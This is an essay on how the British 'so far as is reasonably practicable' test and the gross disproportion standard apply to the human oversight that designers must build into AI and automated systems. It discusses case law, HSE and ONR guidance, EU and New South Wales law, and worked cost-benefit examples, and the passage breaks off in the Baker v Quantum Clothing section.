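# How much human oversight must designers build? The reasonable practicability test applied to AI

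## Oversight capacity and the meaning of "reasonably practicable"

Human oversight of an automated system means that people can notice when the system goes wrong, judge what to do and act in time. Chemical plants, aircraft autopilots and trading software depend on it, as do AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. How well people can oversee a system depends largely on its oversight capacity, which is the time to check, the number of people to do the checking and the means to stop the system that its designers and operators provide.

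Oversight capacity costs money and slows the work, and a designer can always add more, such as a longer pause, another supervisor or a better stop control. British safety law limits what the designer must add through a general rule for most kinds of risk, which is that whoever creates a risk must reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). Some read this as a duty to keep building until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained, while others would weigh cost and benefit evenly. Some people take stricter positions, that designers must build whatever is possible, or must at least meet a fixed minimum whatever the cost.

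### Delay, staffing and interruptibility

Delay is the time a system must leave for a person to check or take over before it acts or continues. For example, an email program may hold each message for a few seconds after the writer presses "send", so a writer who spots the wrong address can still call the message back. Staffing is the number and competence of the people watching, relative to how much they must watch. Two lifeguards may be plenty for a pool with twenty swimmers and far too few for the same pool on a hot Saturday. Interruptibility is the ability to halt a system safely while it is running, as with an escalator's emergency button. An escalator that stopped dead would throw its riders down the steps, so the maker has to design the braking along with the button.

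Each kind of capacity depends on the others. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices. The designer might make the agent hold every payment for an hour, the company might employ a clerk to check the queue, and the clerk might be able to halt the agent without leaving a transfer half finished. The hold is useless if nobody checks the queue, and the clerk cannot stop payments that go out immediately. The shortfall is whatever capacity the designer and the company could have provided but did not.

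Designers have to settle most of this before anyone uses the system. Operators can use a pause only if the system allows one, though they may still ignore it. Even staffing is partly a design question, because the designer decides how many alerts the system raises and what a supervisor sees on the screen, and so how many cases one person can sensibly follow.

Cost is another reason to assess oversight at the design stage. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, accepts in its staff guide *ALARP "at a glance"* that upgrading older plant to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, though it may still expect a partial upgrade or some other measure. A stop control that would have been cheap to include in the original design can therefore become too expensive to require a few years later. If the law considered only the cost of adding it late, a designer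 who left it out would have created their own excuse. The leading case on "reasonably practicable" partly addresses this problem by fixing when the duty-holder (the person or body with the legal duty) must weigh the risk against the burden of reducing it.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The cause was a fossilised tree that formed a "glassy slant", a smooth, slippery face in the rock that does not bind to the material around it. Timber already supported roughly half of the road's four hundred yards, but not the stretch where he died.

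The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, unless that was not reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board, which had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident, argued that securing the road would have cost too much. There had been no sign of the defect, it said, so guarding against it would have meant propping every road in every mine, including the safe ones. The claimant's lawyers argued that the exception covered only unforeseen accidents and interference by outsiders, and that the court should not even hear evidence about the cost of labour and materials. The trial judge found for the Board.

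In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision, but all three judges accepted that disproportionate cost could be a defence. Lord Justice Asquith called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible" and said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice a precaution requires, whether in money, time or trouble. The owner meets the duty if it can show a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The owner must do this weighing before the accident, based on what it knew or should have known at that point.

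The court allowed the Board's plea in principle, but the Board lost because it had offered almost no evidence of the cost of the timber or the size of the risk. According to a summary of the case by CASCAIDr, a legal-advice organisation, the Board's officials "had never applied their minds" to whether they could support the roadway. A designer who never asked what a longer pause would cost is in much the same position, even if the cost would have been too high.

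The judges did not agree on whether to weigh the cost of securing one roadway or all the Board's mines. Lord Justice Asquith thought the Board's evidence was too thin on either basis. Lord Justice Tucker looked first at the particular part of the mine, but would have let the Board show that it had a plan for securing its roads in order of priority and had not yet reached this one. Lord Justice Singleton considered only the one roadway, and saw no reason why the owners could not have secured its whole length when they made it. The same question arises with software, where a confirmation step may cost little in one product but a great deal across everything a company sells. But the claimant's lawyers made a fair point in 1949 that anyone who counts the expense across all the mines must also count all the miners protected.

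Asquith's test built on Lord Atkin's earlier remark in *Coltness Iron Co v Sharp* (1938), about a machine left unguarded for a short time during repairs, and the House of Lords took it up in *Marshall v Gotham Co* (1954). The defence succeeded in *Marshall*, where a gypsum miner had died in a roof fall caused by slickenside, a hidden discontinuity in the rock that no inspection could detect and that had caused no fall in the mine for twenty years. Lord Reid excused the owners from using hydraulic props because the danger was very rare and the trouble and expense would have been considerable, though not prohibitive. The props would also have given nothing like complete protection and would have created a false sense of security. These last two reasons also apply to human supervisors, who can make a system seem safer than it is.

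The UK Supreme Court has criticised Asquith's word "gross" as a gloss on the statute, but HSE continues to use it.

### From the duty to the level of risk

HSE's staff guide treats SFAIRP ("so far as is reasonably practicable") and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as interchangeable except in formal legal documents. SFAIRP is the statutory wording for the duty, and engineers use ALARP to describe the level of risk that remains once someone has met it. Prosecutors and engineers apply the same test, whichever term they use.

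In HSE's view, the test starts from a presumption that the duty-holder will adopt the measure, which only a grossly disproportionate sacrifice can rebut. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees is plainly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. No formula settles the cases in between, although engineers often use a "disproportion factor", the number of times the cost may exceed the value of the safety gained before a measure is no longer required.

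Before any computation, inspectors usually ask whether the duty-holder follows relevant good practice, meaning the measures HSE already recognises as satisfying the law for that hazard. Where a recognised standard exists, the duty-holder must follow it or show that some other measure works at least as well. The duration of the danger makes little difference. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, HSE expects one even when the machine runs for only a few minutes. A few firms with unusually high standards do not, however, set the standard for everyone else.

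Where a new technology has no settled good practice, HSE expects duty-holders to follow whatever partly relevant practice there is, ask what more they could do, and weigh each further measure from first principles. Much of AI oversight probably falls into this category, as there is no long-established rule on how many AI agents one person may supervise. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for chemical sites where a major accident is possible and since withdrawn, reduced the exercise to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" For AI oversight, a designer would answer these by listing everything in the shortfall and giving a reason for each item.

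The larger a risk already is, the stronger the justification must be for not reducing it further. HSE sorts risks using the tolerability of risk framework, first published in 1988 for nuclear power stations and later extended to hazards in general. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) shows the framework as a triangle with the greatest risks at the top. In the top region the risk is intolerable (the document's label is "unacceptable"), and whoever runs the activity must reduce the risk or, barring exceptional circumstances, give up the activity, whatever its benefits. In the middle region people tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided it is ALARP. The bottom region is the broadly acceptable one, where HSE regards the risk as insignificant and would not usually press for further reduction. The legal duty still applies there, so a duty-holder who notices a cheap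 improvement should make it.

HSE attaches numbers to the boundaries for the risk of death. The intolerable region begins at about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear the risk for the benefit of society at large. The broadly acceptable region lies below about 1 in a million a year for both groups. HSE calls these figures guidelines and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the annual fatality rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in the service sector, both so far below the limit for workers that staying under it proves little. Most industrial risks of death fall in the middle region, where the duty-holder still has to consider the possible measures and justify leaving any out.

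A hazard may pose a low risk to each person and still cause more total harm than society will accept, so HSE considers "societal concerns" separately from individual risk. For a single major industrial site, it proposes that an accident killing fifty or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The distinction is important for software with a very large number of users. If an AI service exposed each of fifty million people to a one-in-a-million annual risk of death, each user's risk would be at the edge of the broadly acceptable region, but the service would kill about fifty people a year.

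### Who owes the duty, and who must prove it

The general duties in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* require employers to protect their employees, and other people whom their work affects, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 6 places a similar duty on anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work. They must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its design and construction make it safe whenever a person at work sets, uses, cleans or maintains it. They must carry out the necessary testing, give customers adequate information, and send revised information if a serious risk comes to light. Designers and manufacturers must also do the research needed to discover risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, to eliminate or minimise them.

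Section 6 covers only matters within the duty-holder's control and excludes dangers that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A buyer's written undertaking to take specified steps that will make the article safe also relieves the designer of the duty to whatever extent is reasonable. For example, the maker of an automated crane might sell it on the buyer's written promise to keep a trained operator beside the stop control. Staffing is easy to hand over, but delay and interruptibility are harder because a buyer cannot ordinarily add them to a finished machine.

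Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, a person accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. In 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that such defendants will already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). Section 40 puts the lesson of Edwards into statute. A designer of oversight therefore has reason to keep a record of the pauses, staffing levels and stop controls they considered and rejected, and why, since they may need it as evidence.

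### How well the law fits AI

It is uncertain whether an AI system is an "article". *General interpretation of Part I*, the definitions section of the 1974 Act, defines an article for use at work as plant designed for people at work to use or operate, or a component of such plant. The definition of "plant" includes "any machinery, equipment or appliance" but does not mention software. The program that steers a warehouse robot looks like a component of the robot. An AI assistant that office staff use through a web browser is a more doubtful case. It is arguably equipment, but the Act defines "supply" as sale, lease, hire or hire-purchase, terms that do not easily describe a subscription to a program running on someone else's computers.

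The government has taken the broad view of section 6. The Department for Work and Pensions told Parliament that the section "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software", and that it is for the maker or supplier to devise sufficient tests, according to an answer republished by the website Parallel Parliament. According to the trade publication HSE Network, HSE published a position in January 2026 that treats AI as covered by existing law. HSE expects a risk assessment wherever a use of AI affects health and safety at work, with controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. These statements show how officials will read the Act, but they do not bind a court.

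Even the broad view leaves gaps. HSE applies section 6 only where no more specific product safety law does, so a machine with AI built into it may come under rules with a different standard. The duty also covers only matters within the designer's control, which affects AI developers differently. A company that runs its model on its own servers can lengthen a pause or halt the system at any time, but one that releases the model for others to download gives up most of that power and may therefore have a narrower duty.

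Harms other than injury are the larger difficulty. The Act's definition of personal injury includes disease and any impairment of a person's physical or mental condition, so it would cover a supervisor's breakdown caused by a system's relentless alerts. It would mostly not cover the harm done by a system that wrongly refuses loans, leaks medical records or empties a bank account, unless the victim's health suffered too. For these harms, "reasonably practicable" is at most an analogy. Asquith's scales are not limited to bodily risk, and a designer can still compare the expected harm with the cost of a longer delay or a second reviewer. But HSE's numerical limits concern only death, and there is no comparable figure for the rate of wrongful loan refusals at which a lender ought to stop using the system.

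## Building until the cost is grossly disproportionate

Lord Justice Asquith required mine owners to take precautions against a fall unless the cost of the timber was grossly disproportionate to the danger, not merely greater than it. A designer must therefore normally build in a longer pause even if it would cost somewhat more than the harm it prevents. With a disproportion factor of 3, a measure that provides £1 million of safety benefit is compulsory unless it costs more than £3 million.

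### Why the comparison is tilted

The company that runs an automated system usually keeps the savings from minimal oversight, while the people around the system bear the danger. A climber who buys a cheap rope both saves the money and bears the risk, so we can let her decide whether the saving is worth it. If employers only had to weigh cost and risk equally, they could expose workers to a danger whenever this saved slightly more than the official value of the lives at stake, and the workers would see none of the money. The gross disproportion test requires a much better reason than a small saving.

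The employer also supplies the figures. It knows its costs better than any inspector does, and it gains from overestimating them and underestimating the risk. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's checklist from the files of a pipeline operators' association, accordingly tells inspectors to challenge costs that look excessive and to disallow "gold plating". The disproportion factor also makes exaggeration less effective. If costs and benefits are weighed equally, an employer can avoid a measure that only just pays for itself by slightly exaggerating its cost, but with a factor of 3 it would have to treble its estimate.

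Uncertainty about the risk is another reason to require spending until the cost is grossly disproportionate. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of chemical plants and other major hazards, an estimate of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Suppose an engineer expects an accident once in a thousand years, and the true rate is equally likely to be a tenth of that, exactly that, or ten times that. The average is 3.7 times the engineer's figure, because underestimating the rate tenfold adds far more to the average than overestimating it tenfold takes away. A company that gave costs and benefits equal weight, using the engineer's figure, would therefore spend too little even if equal weighing were all that was required.

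This argument has a limit, since HSE's note already expects companies to use cautious estimates. A company that has raised its estimate of the risk to allow for doubt can fairly object to a factor that allows for the same doubt again. The argument also weakens as accident records accumulate, unlike the point about who gains and who is exposed. There are few such records for AI oversight. A valve maker can look up how often a given kind of valve sticks, but a designer has no comparable figure for how often a tired supervisor will miss a bad decision by a model released last month.

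### How regulators apply the test

The method begins with relevant good practice, which HSE treats as a baseline that cost-benefit analysis cannot undermine. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees safety at Britain's nuclear sites, also starts there in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025). In that document, "good" means good enough to meet the legal duty, while "best practice" goes beyond what the law requires. Good practice is regulatory policy rather than law. Approved codes of practice carry the most weight in court, followed by regulators' published guidance, other written standards, and finally an industry's unwritten habits.

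Next the duty-holder lists what else it could do, beginning with the safest option. ONR prefers eliminating a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it. Among controls, it prefers engineered protection to administrative arrangements. A person watching a screen is an administrative arrangement, so human oversight ranks below engineered protection. A designer who proposes a supervisor should first explain why the system cannot be made safe without one, or why a physical barrier or an automatic cut-out would not be enough. The list should also include partial measures and combinations. ONR notes that a quick, simple measure can sometimes reduce the risk while a fuller one is being built.

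The duty-holder then puts a value on the risk that each option would remove. UKOPA's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At the values then in use (£1.25 million for a death, £140,000 for a serious injury and £11,000 for a slight one), removing the risk entirely is worth £6,250 for the deaths, £1,400 for the serious injuries and £550 for the slight ones, a total of £8,200. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £82,000.

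That is a small sum for preventing a disaster, and it seems inconsistent with HSE's own illustration that £1 million is plainly not too much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. At the checklist's odds and over the same 25 years, preventing 150 deaths would be worth about £47,000, or £470,000 with a factor of 10. HSE doesn't state the odds in its illustration, so the two do not strictly conflict. But on this arithmetic, a rare disaster is likely to justify much less spending than most people would guess.

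The company subtracts any savings a new stop control brings, such as less damage to equipment, from its cost before comparing that cost with the safety benefit. HSE discounts future costs at 3.5% a year but future safety benefits at an effective 1.5%, reasoning that people value safety more as they grow richer. Over 25 years, this lowers the ratio of a steady yearly cost to a steady yearly benefit by about a fifth.

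Finally the duty-holder compares the two sides. It may leave a measure out only if

cost > disproportion factor × value of the risk removed.

An equivalent method divides the cost of a measure by the number of deaths it prevents, and then divides the result by the official value of preventing a fatality. ONR disregards whether the company can afford the measure, so a start-up and a multinational owe the same precautions against the same risk. (Difficulty in finding the means may still count towards the time or trouble a measure involves.)

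Neither regulator accepts this comparison on its own. ONR describes gross disproportion as primarily a matter of qualitative argument. HSE also expects companies to do a sensitivity analysis, varying their assumptions to see whether the answer changes, particularly when they want to show that a measure is unnecessary.

### How large the factor should be

As HSE points out, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on when a disproportion becomes gross, so the numbers in use are rules of thumb. The best known come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to ONR, HSE's former director general John Locke suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, about 2 where the risk is low and around 10 where it is high.

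HSE's major hazards inspectors start from the tolerability of risk framework instead. Near the broadly acceptable region, they use a factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, because the figures are so uncertain that a ratio of 2 may not differ meaningfully from 1. At the boundary with the intolerable region, they use at least 10. Between the two, they rely on professional judgement.

These figures conflict. Locke's 3 is a maximum for workers, while the inspectors' 10 is a minimum for anyone at the intolerable boundary, so a worker close to a 1-in-1,000 annual risk of death gets much more protection under the inspectors' rule. UKOPA's checklist describes a factor above 10 as unlikely in its explosion example, but requires the company to justify any smaller factor.

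Raising the factor as risk increases is easier to defend than any particular number. In the intolerable region cost is hardly ever an excuse, so the factor is effectively unlimited. If the factor stayed at 2 up to that boundary, someone just below it would have scarcely more protection than an office worker, while someone just above it would have almost complete protection. A rising factor smooths out this jump. It also favours people who already carry a heavy risk, who have a stronger claim to the next improvement than people who carry almost none. HSE's inspectors also apply a higher factor to accidents that could harm many people at once, and may take account of nearby schools and hospitals.

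### An invented example: the port yard

In an imaginary port yard, 100 workers share the space with automated vehicles. Together they face 0.05 expected deaths a year, or one every twenty years. A prevented death is worth £2.5 million. The operator considers a stop control, then a second supervisor, then a longer pause before each vehicle moves. The figure for each measure is the number of deaths it avoids once the earlier measures are in place.

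| Measure added | Cost a year | Deaths avoided a year | Value of deaths avoided | Cost ÷ value | Required at factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop control | £25,000 | 0.02 | £50,000 | 0.5 | 1, 3 and 10 |
| Second supervisor | £100,000 | 0.016 | £40,000 | 2.5 | 3 and 10 |
| Longer pause | £150,000 | 0.01 | £25,000 | 6 | 10 only |

An operator using a factor of 1 installs only the stop control, which leaves about one expected death every 33 years. With a factor of 3, the operator adds the second supervisor, and the interval lengthens to about 71 years. With a factor of 10, the operator also adds the pause, and the interval lengthens to 250 years. The pause costs £15 million for each death it prevents, six times the official value.

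The choice of factor is open to argument. Each worker starts with a 1 in 2,000 annual risk of death, half of HSE's limit for workers. Locke's ceiling of 3 would let the operator leave out the pause. The major hazards inspectors' approach, with a factor of at least 10 at a risk of 1 in 1,000, would probably require it. The operator might reply that the stop control and the supervisor have already reduced the risk to about 1 in 7,000, so the factor for the pause should be lower, and HSE has no rule that settles this.

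The answer also depends on how the operator groups the measures. Together, the three cost £275,000 and prevent deaths valued at £115,000, a ratio of 2.4, so the package passes at a factor of 3 even though the pause alone fails. HSE asks companies to judge each option, or combination of options, against the same baseline, which leaves room for either approach. I would not rely on the package figure, because the good return on the stop control masks the poor return on the pause.

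Judging measures one at a time can also mislead, because the value of one may depend on another. An operator who weighed the cost of the pause before hiring anyone to use it could appear to show that it was worthless.

UKOPA's checklist says that some inputs to these estimates may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more, and that a ratio exceeding the chosen disproportion factor by less than this is not a compelling reason to leave a measure out. With a disproportion factor of 3, the pause's ratio is only twice the limit, so the calculation alone does not excuse the operator from including it. If the pause actually prevented 0.03 deaths a year, its ratio would be 2, which is below the limit.

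The table also counts only deaths. If the pause prevented one serious injury every five years, its ratio would drop from 6 to about 2.8, even with the injury valued at the 2003 sum of £140,000.

### ALARP in European AI law

HSE and ONR wrote their guidance for factories, chemical plants and reactors. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued for applying the same test to AI while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the Act. The European Commission's draft required providers to reduce the risks of high-risk systems "as far as possible". The Commission had earlier interpreted those words, for medical devices, as leaving no room for economic considerations. The European Parliament's amendments added reasonableness and a weighing of risk against benefit. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the Parliament's approach, and suggested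 ALARP as a possible "third way" if the institutions could not agree.

The argument draws on negligence law, in which courts consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the usefulness of the activity. All four matter for AI. Providers pass the cost of precautions on to the public, and the systems with the most to offer, such as those that sort emergency patients, often work where mistakes do the most damage. A requirement that makes such a system unaffordable may leave patients with something worse. Precautions can also reduce usefulness directly, which is why cars aren't limited to 5 km an hour.

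Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that this sort of balancing lets commercial providers resolve every doubt in their own favour. They propose giving safety more weight than cost, as ALARP does, and letting the permitted disproportion between the two grow with the risk. They think this suits AI particularly well because its risks have a "fat tail", meaning that very grave outcomes are improbable but not negligible. The extra weight on safety makes self-serving estimates less rewarding, as the port operator would find, but it does not prevent them, so the proposal depends on how well the estimates are checked.

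The final AI Act asks providers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads ALARP into this text. On this reading, the Act's prohibited uses correspond to the intolerable region and its high-risk systems to the middle one, and a measure is "appropriate", the Act's term, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Human oversight must be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. Teichmann suggests that a system for sorting emergency patients might need someone able to step in at once, while one that screens CVs might need only periodic audits and an override.

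Teichmann also connects the test to the Act's references to the "state of the art". As techniques improve, a provider can do more at reasonable cost, so it may leave less residual risk. In the port yard, if better sensors halved the cost of the longer pause, the ratio would fall from 6 to 3 and the operator would have to reconsider the pause.

This is an attractive proposal for interpreting the Act, but the Act does not expressly adopt the ALARP test. Teichmann bases the gross disproportion standard on the Act itself and a paper about investment risk, and cites no court decision that applies the standard to AI. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible" as another way of expressing ALARP, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that the Commission objected in 2010 when a medical device standard did the same. The tiers don't match exactly either, because British duty-holders must take reasonably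 practicable measures even where the risk is broadly acceptable, whereas the AI Act places no mandatory requirements on minimal-risk systems. A provider who cited gross disproportion to an EU regulator today could not count on the argument succeeding.

### The New South Wales Act

New South Wales has written reasonable practicability into a law on AI at work. The Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 received assent on 18 February 2026 and amends the state's main safety statute, the Work Health and Safety Act 2011. It defines a digital work system as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform, according to *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a summary by the state regulator, SafeWork NSW. That definition would cover the port yard's vehicles and the software that assigns the day's jobs.

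The Act makes clear that a business's existing general duty includes ensuring, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems does not put workers at risk. It also adds section 21A, about systems that allocate work. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), in the version that went to the upper house, required businesses to consider whether such allocation leads to excessive workloads, performance metrics or surveillance, or to unlawful discrimination. *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*, an article in the lawyers' journal LSJ, calls this Australia's first express safety duty aimed specifically at digital work systems.

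Section 21A affects oversight mostly through staffing. If software assigns each supervisor forty vehicles to watch, the business must consider whether that workload is excessive, for the sake of both the supervisor and the people on the ground. The general duty covers delay and interruptibility, because a vehicle that nobody can stop puts workers at risk no matter how sensibly the software allocates jobs.

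Section 18 of the 2011 Act defines "reasonably practicable" as what a person can reasonably do to ensure health and safety after weighing all the relevant matters, including how likely the risk is, how much harm it might cause, what the person knows or ought to know about the risk and the ways of reducing it, and whether suitable ways are available. The person considers cost only after assessing the risk and the available measures, and must then ask whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The New South Wales legislature put the word "grossly" in the statute, whereas in Britain the requirement of gross disproportion comes from a judge. But the section sets no disproportion factor, so the port operator would still have to argue about the longer pause.

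The Act will also let permit holders, who are union officials with a right of entry, require a business to give them reasonable help to access and inspect a digital work system when they suspect a breach. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice and follow SafeWork NSW guidelines. *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws*, a briefing by the law firm Mallesons, puts the maximum fine for refusing at $66,770 for a company and $13,310 for an individual, and notes that a business doesn't have to help if doing so would break another law.

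The sources differ on what permit holders can do without the guidelines. According to Mallesons, they cannot enter a workplace to inspect digital systems until guidelines cover such inspections. According to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, they already have a right to inspect any work system, including a digital one, and only the power to demand assistance is new. In practice, the assistance may matter more than the right of entry, because an official can see that a guard rail is missing but would learn little from looking at a server.

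As of June 2026, only the Act's provisions on drafting the guidelines were in force. The government has not announced when the new duty and the inspection power will start. They will start at least one month after SafeWork NSW publishes the guidelines, and it must consult the public first. The delay affects section 21A more than the general duty, because SafeWork NSW describes the change to the general duty as a clarification of what businesses must already do.

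National rules may overtake the state's. The minister must review the Act if Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, develops model laws on substantially the same subject. In October 2026 a major safety review proposed new protections from AI and workplace surveillance, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks*, a release from the ACTU, Australia's trade union federation. Safe Work Australia had already published guidance on AI risks at work in July, as the trade magazine Food Processing reported in *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*. Such guidance can become the good practice that later judgements start from.

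### A tiny chance of catastrophe

The port operator could at least estimate how many people its vehicles might kill. Some AI developers worry about systems that could kill almost everyone, for which the same calculation can require very high spending. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing eight billion people. That is 8,000 expected deaths a year, worth £20 billion at the port yard's value of £2.5 million each. An oversight measure that cut the chance by a tenth would be worth £2 billion a year, and with a factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £20 billion a year on it. If the chance were one in a billion, the limit would be £20 million a year. We could not determine from any accident record which probability is right, even though the spending limit differs a thousandfold between them.

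In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They observe that if there were even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would "appear to be infinite". They conclude that developers need rigorous, context-specific risk assessment, and that ALARP eases the difficulty because whoever is responsible for the risk might choose to deploy the system anyway if reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained.

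As it stands, this reply does not work. ALARP compares cost with the risk removed. If the harm is infinite, even a slight reduction in its probability has infinite value, so no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. Applying a disproportion factor of 3 or 10 changes nothing. Appealing to ALARP therefore presupposes that the comparison can favour stopping, which is the point in dispute.

The test works much better for large but limited harms. Feakins and colleagues quote a definition of catastrophe from earlier work on AI safety cases that starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. If a catastrophe causing 2,000 deaths, valued at £5 billion, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is £500,000 a year. Halving that chance would be worth £250,000 a year, and a disproportion factor of 10 would require the developer to spend up to £2.5 million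 a year to do it. A developer could run out of reasonable measures at that level. The result depends heavily on the probability, but no more than it does for a chemical plant.

For extreme harms, HSE's own guidance offers a better answer than the formula. HSE applies the precautionary principle under two conditions. First, evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis must give good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote. Second, the science must be too uncertain for cost-benefit analysis to rule a measure out with confidence. Inspectors then expect the company to take the measures that look reasonable on their face. Merely imagined catastrophes do not qualify, because there must be a credible account of how the harm would come about. Developers also cannot dismiss a harm as too unlikely when nobody can measure its probability.

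Precautions also need a credible account of how they would reduce the risk. Suppose a developer holds an AI agent's riskiest actions for an hour, and reviewers finish checking them in ten minutes. Extending the hold to a day would be costly and, unless someone can explain what the reviewers would do with the other 23 hours, would not make a catastrophe any less likely. The developer can refuse the extension without estimating the size of the disaster. I think the objection loses most of its force here, because it assumes that every extra precaution reduces the risk at least slightly. Some don't reduce it at all, and others create new risks, as when a stop control triggers by mistake at a dangerous moment.

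Some measures would probably reduce the chance of catastrophe, at enormous cost. Feakins and colleagues would let the responsible party weigh that cost, but HSE's framework first requires deciding whether anyone may run the risk at all. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an industrial accident that kills fifty people equals 0.01 expected deaths a year. HSE has never extended this limit to the whole world. Scaling it in simple proportion would give a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year for eight billion deaths. A developer who believed its system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would be far above that limit, and could not use the cost of better oversight to justify continuing to run the system.

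## Weighing cost and benefit evenly

When cost and benefit are weighed evenly, a designer stops adding oversight once the next measure would cost more than the harm it prevents. The disproportion factor is always 1, so the port yard would have only its stop control. Supporters argue that this saves more lives overall, because money spent on a slight risk cannot also be spent on a serious one.

Suppose a haulage company could spend £240,000 a year on a second person to watch its warehouse robots, which would prevent one death every fifty years. For the same money it could give its lorry drivers longer rests, which would prevent six deaths over the same period. The watcher costs £12 million for each death prevented, and the rests cost £2 million. If preventing a death is worth £2.5 million, weighing cost and benefit evenly requires the rests but not the watcher. Multiplying the benefit by 10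 requires both, and a company that cannot pay for both may choose the one an inspector asked about most recently. If it chose the watcher, five more people would die over the fifty years than if it chose the rests.

This argument works best where a single budget pays for everything, as in a public hospital. A private company that leaves out the watcher may pay its shareholders more instead. A supporter of the even balance could reply that competition eventually lowers prices, and that the official value of a prevented death already reflects what people would give up for a little more safety. But customers would get the lower prices while the people working beside the robots bore the extra risk.

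The argument is stronger for staffing, because skilled supervisors can be harder to find than money. An engineer who spends the day approving one AI agent's harmless file changes cannot also supervise the agent that runs the payroll.

The fish protections at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in Somerset, are a well-known British example of lopsided spending. The station must have three, which will cost its developer, EDF, more than $926 million, according to Carbonez (2026) in *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development*. One of them, a network of underwater speakers that drives fish away from the cooling pipes, should save fewer than one salmon, six river lamprey, 18 allis shad and between 100 and 528 twaite shad a year. These protections come from environmental law rather than ALARP, but Fingleton (2025), in the government-commissioned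 *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, complains that under both, companies spend huge sums for tiny gains.

### The ratchet

A weighted test can also become stricter over time without anyone deciding to make it so. Suppose a factor of 10 obliges one company to adopt a measure that costs five times the harm it prevents. Other companies copy it, and regulators come to see it as relevant good practice. A company with a tenth of the risk must then adopt it too, although there it costs fifty times the harm it prevents. When the first company next reviews its safety, it starts from the higher standard and looks for further measures to add.

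American nuclear companies have complained of something similar. For fifty years they have had to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now proposes to drop the rule. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Brumfiel that the rule was a fair idea but in practice forced companies into increasingly stringent measures. The proposal also has a political purpose, since the Trump administration wants more nuclear power for AI data centres.

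Switching to a factor of 1 would not by itself stop the ratchet. As long as regulators expect companies to follow good practice without a fresh calculation, the low-risk company must still copy the high-risk one. A factor above 1 does make the problem worse, because more expensive measures pass the test in the first place.

### Baker v Quantum Clothing

British opponents of the weighted test rely heavily on one sentence in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a UK Supreme Court case about knitting industry workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire who had lost hearing after years of noise between 85 and 90 decibels. An official code of practice from 1972 had set the limit at 90. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if there was "at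 least a substantial disproportion" between the burden and the risk.

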